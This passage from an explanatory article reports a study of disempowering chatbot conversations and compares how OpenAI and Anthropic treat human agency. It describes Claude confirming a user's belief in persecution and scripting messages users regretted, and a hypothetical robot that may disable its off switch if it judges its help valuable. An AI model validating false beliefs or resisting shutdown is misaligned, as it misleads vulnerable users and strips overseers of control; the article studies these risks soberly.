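Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that a network of people was persecuting them. In others, users asked Claude for the exact wording of messages to partners and relatives, sent them, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

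Users usually asked for this kind of help. In a separate set of over 500,000 rated conversations, users gave above-average ratings to potentially disempowering ones, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgments or actions. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that someone had already acted against their values, since those signs often included regret, but above average when someone had adopted false beliefs. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect help that people regret, but not falsehoods that people still believe.

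The researchers also tested a *preference model*, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer and then use to train the chatbot. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, and used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. This had little effect on how often the answers were disempowering, so this model was neither encouraging such answers nor preventing them.

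Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations. The researchers can't say why. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The figures come from one company's chatbot, and the researchers saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. People who act on bad advice may never return to mention it, so the counts of actual harm are probably too low. The study also doesn't compare these users with people who asked a friend or used a search engine. It is good evidence that people sometimes willingly hand over personal decisions, but weaker evidence about how much control they lose overall.

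The researchers connect their findings to gradual disempowerment. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with independent AI systems. If those teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, economic and cultural life could drift away from what people want while people still nominally do the work.

### How developers treat human agency

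OpenAI and Anthropic both include human agency in the documents that describe how their models should behave, but neither treats it as a quantity to maximize. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that a model should serve what people value, within boundaries OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of what they value. This is much closer to goal inference than to empowerment, and agency is one of the limits on how a model may help.

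Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should respect people's choices, including ones it wouldn't make, and support their empowerment by default. It should give higher priority to not undermining human oversight of AI. Claude may object to an instruction or decline to take part, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or resist shutdown to get its way. Heitzig and Potham's robot, by contrast, may disable its off switch if it judges its help valuable enough.

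The constitution also addresses the danger that Kulveit and colleagues see in automated armies and bureaucracies. In the past, anyone seizing power illegitimately needed many people to cooperate. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, just as those people could have refused. Such a refusal conflicts with Potham and Harms's single aim if the principal is seizing power.

The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. One person who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, while another may want to improve their skills. Claude has to judge what each person wants, which is the kind of guess an empowerment objective is meant to avoid.
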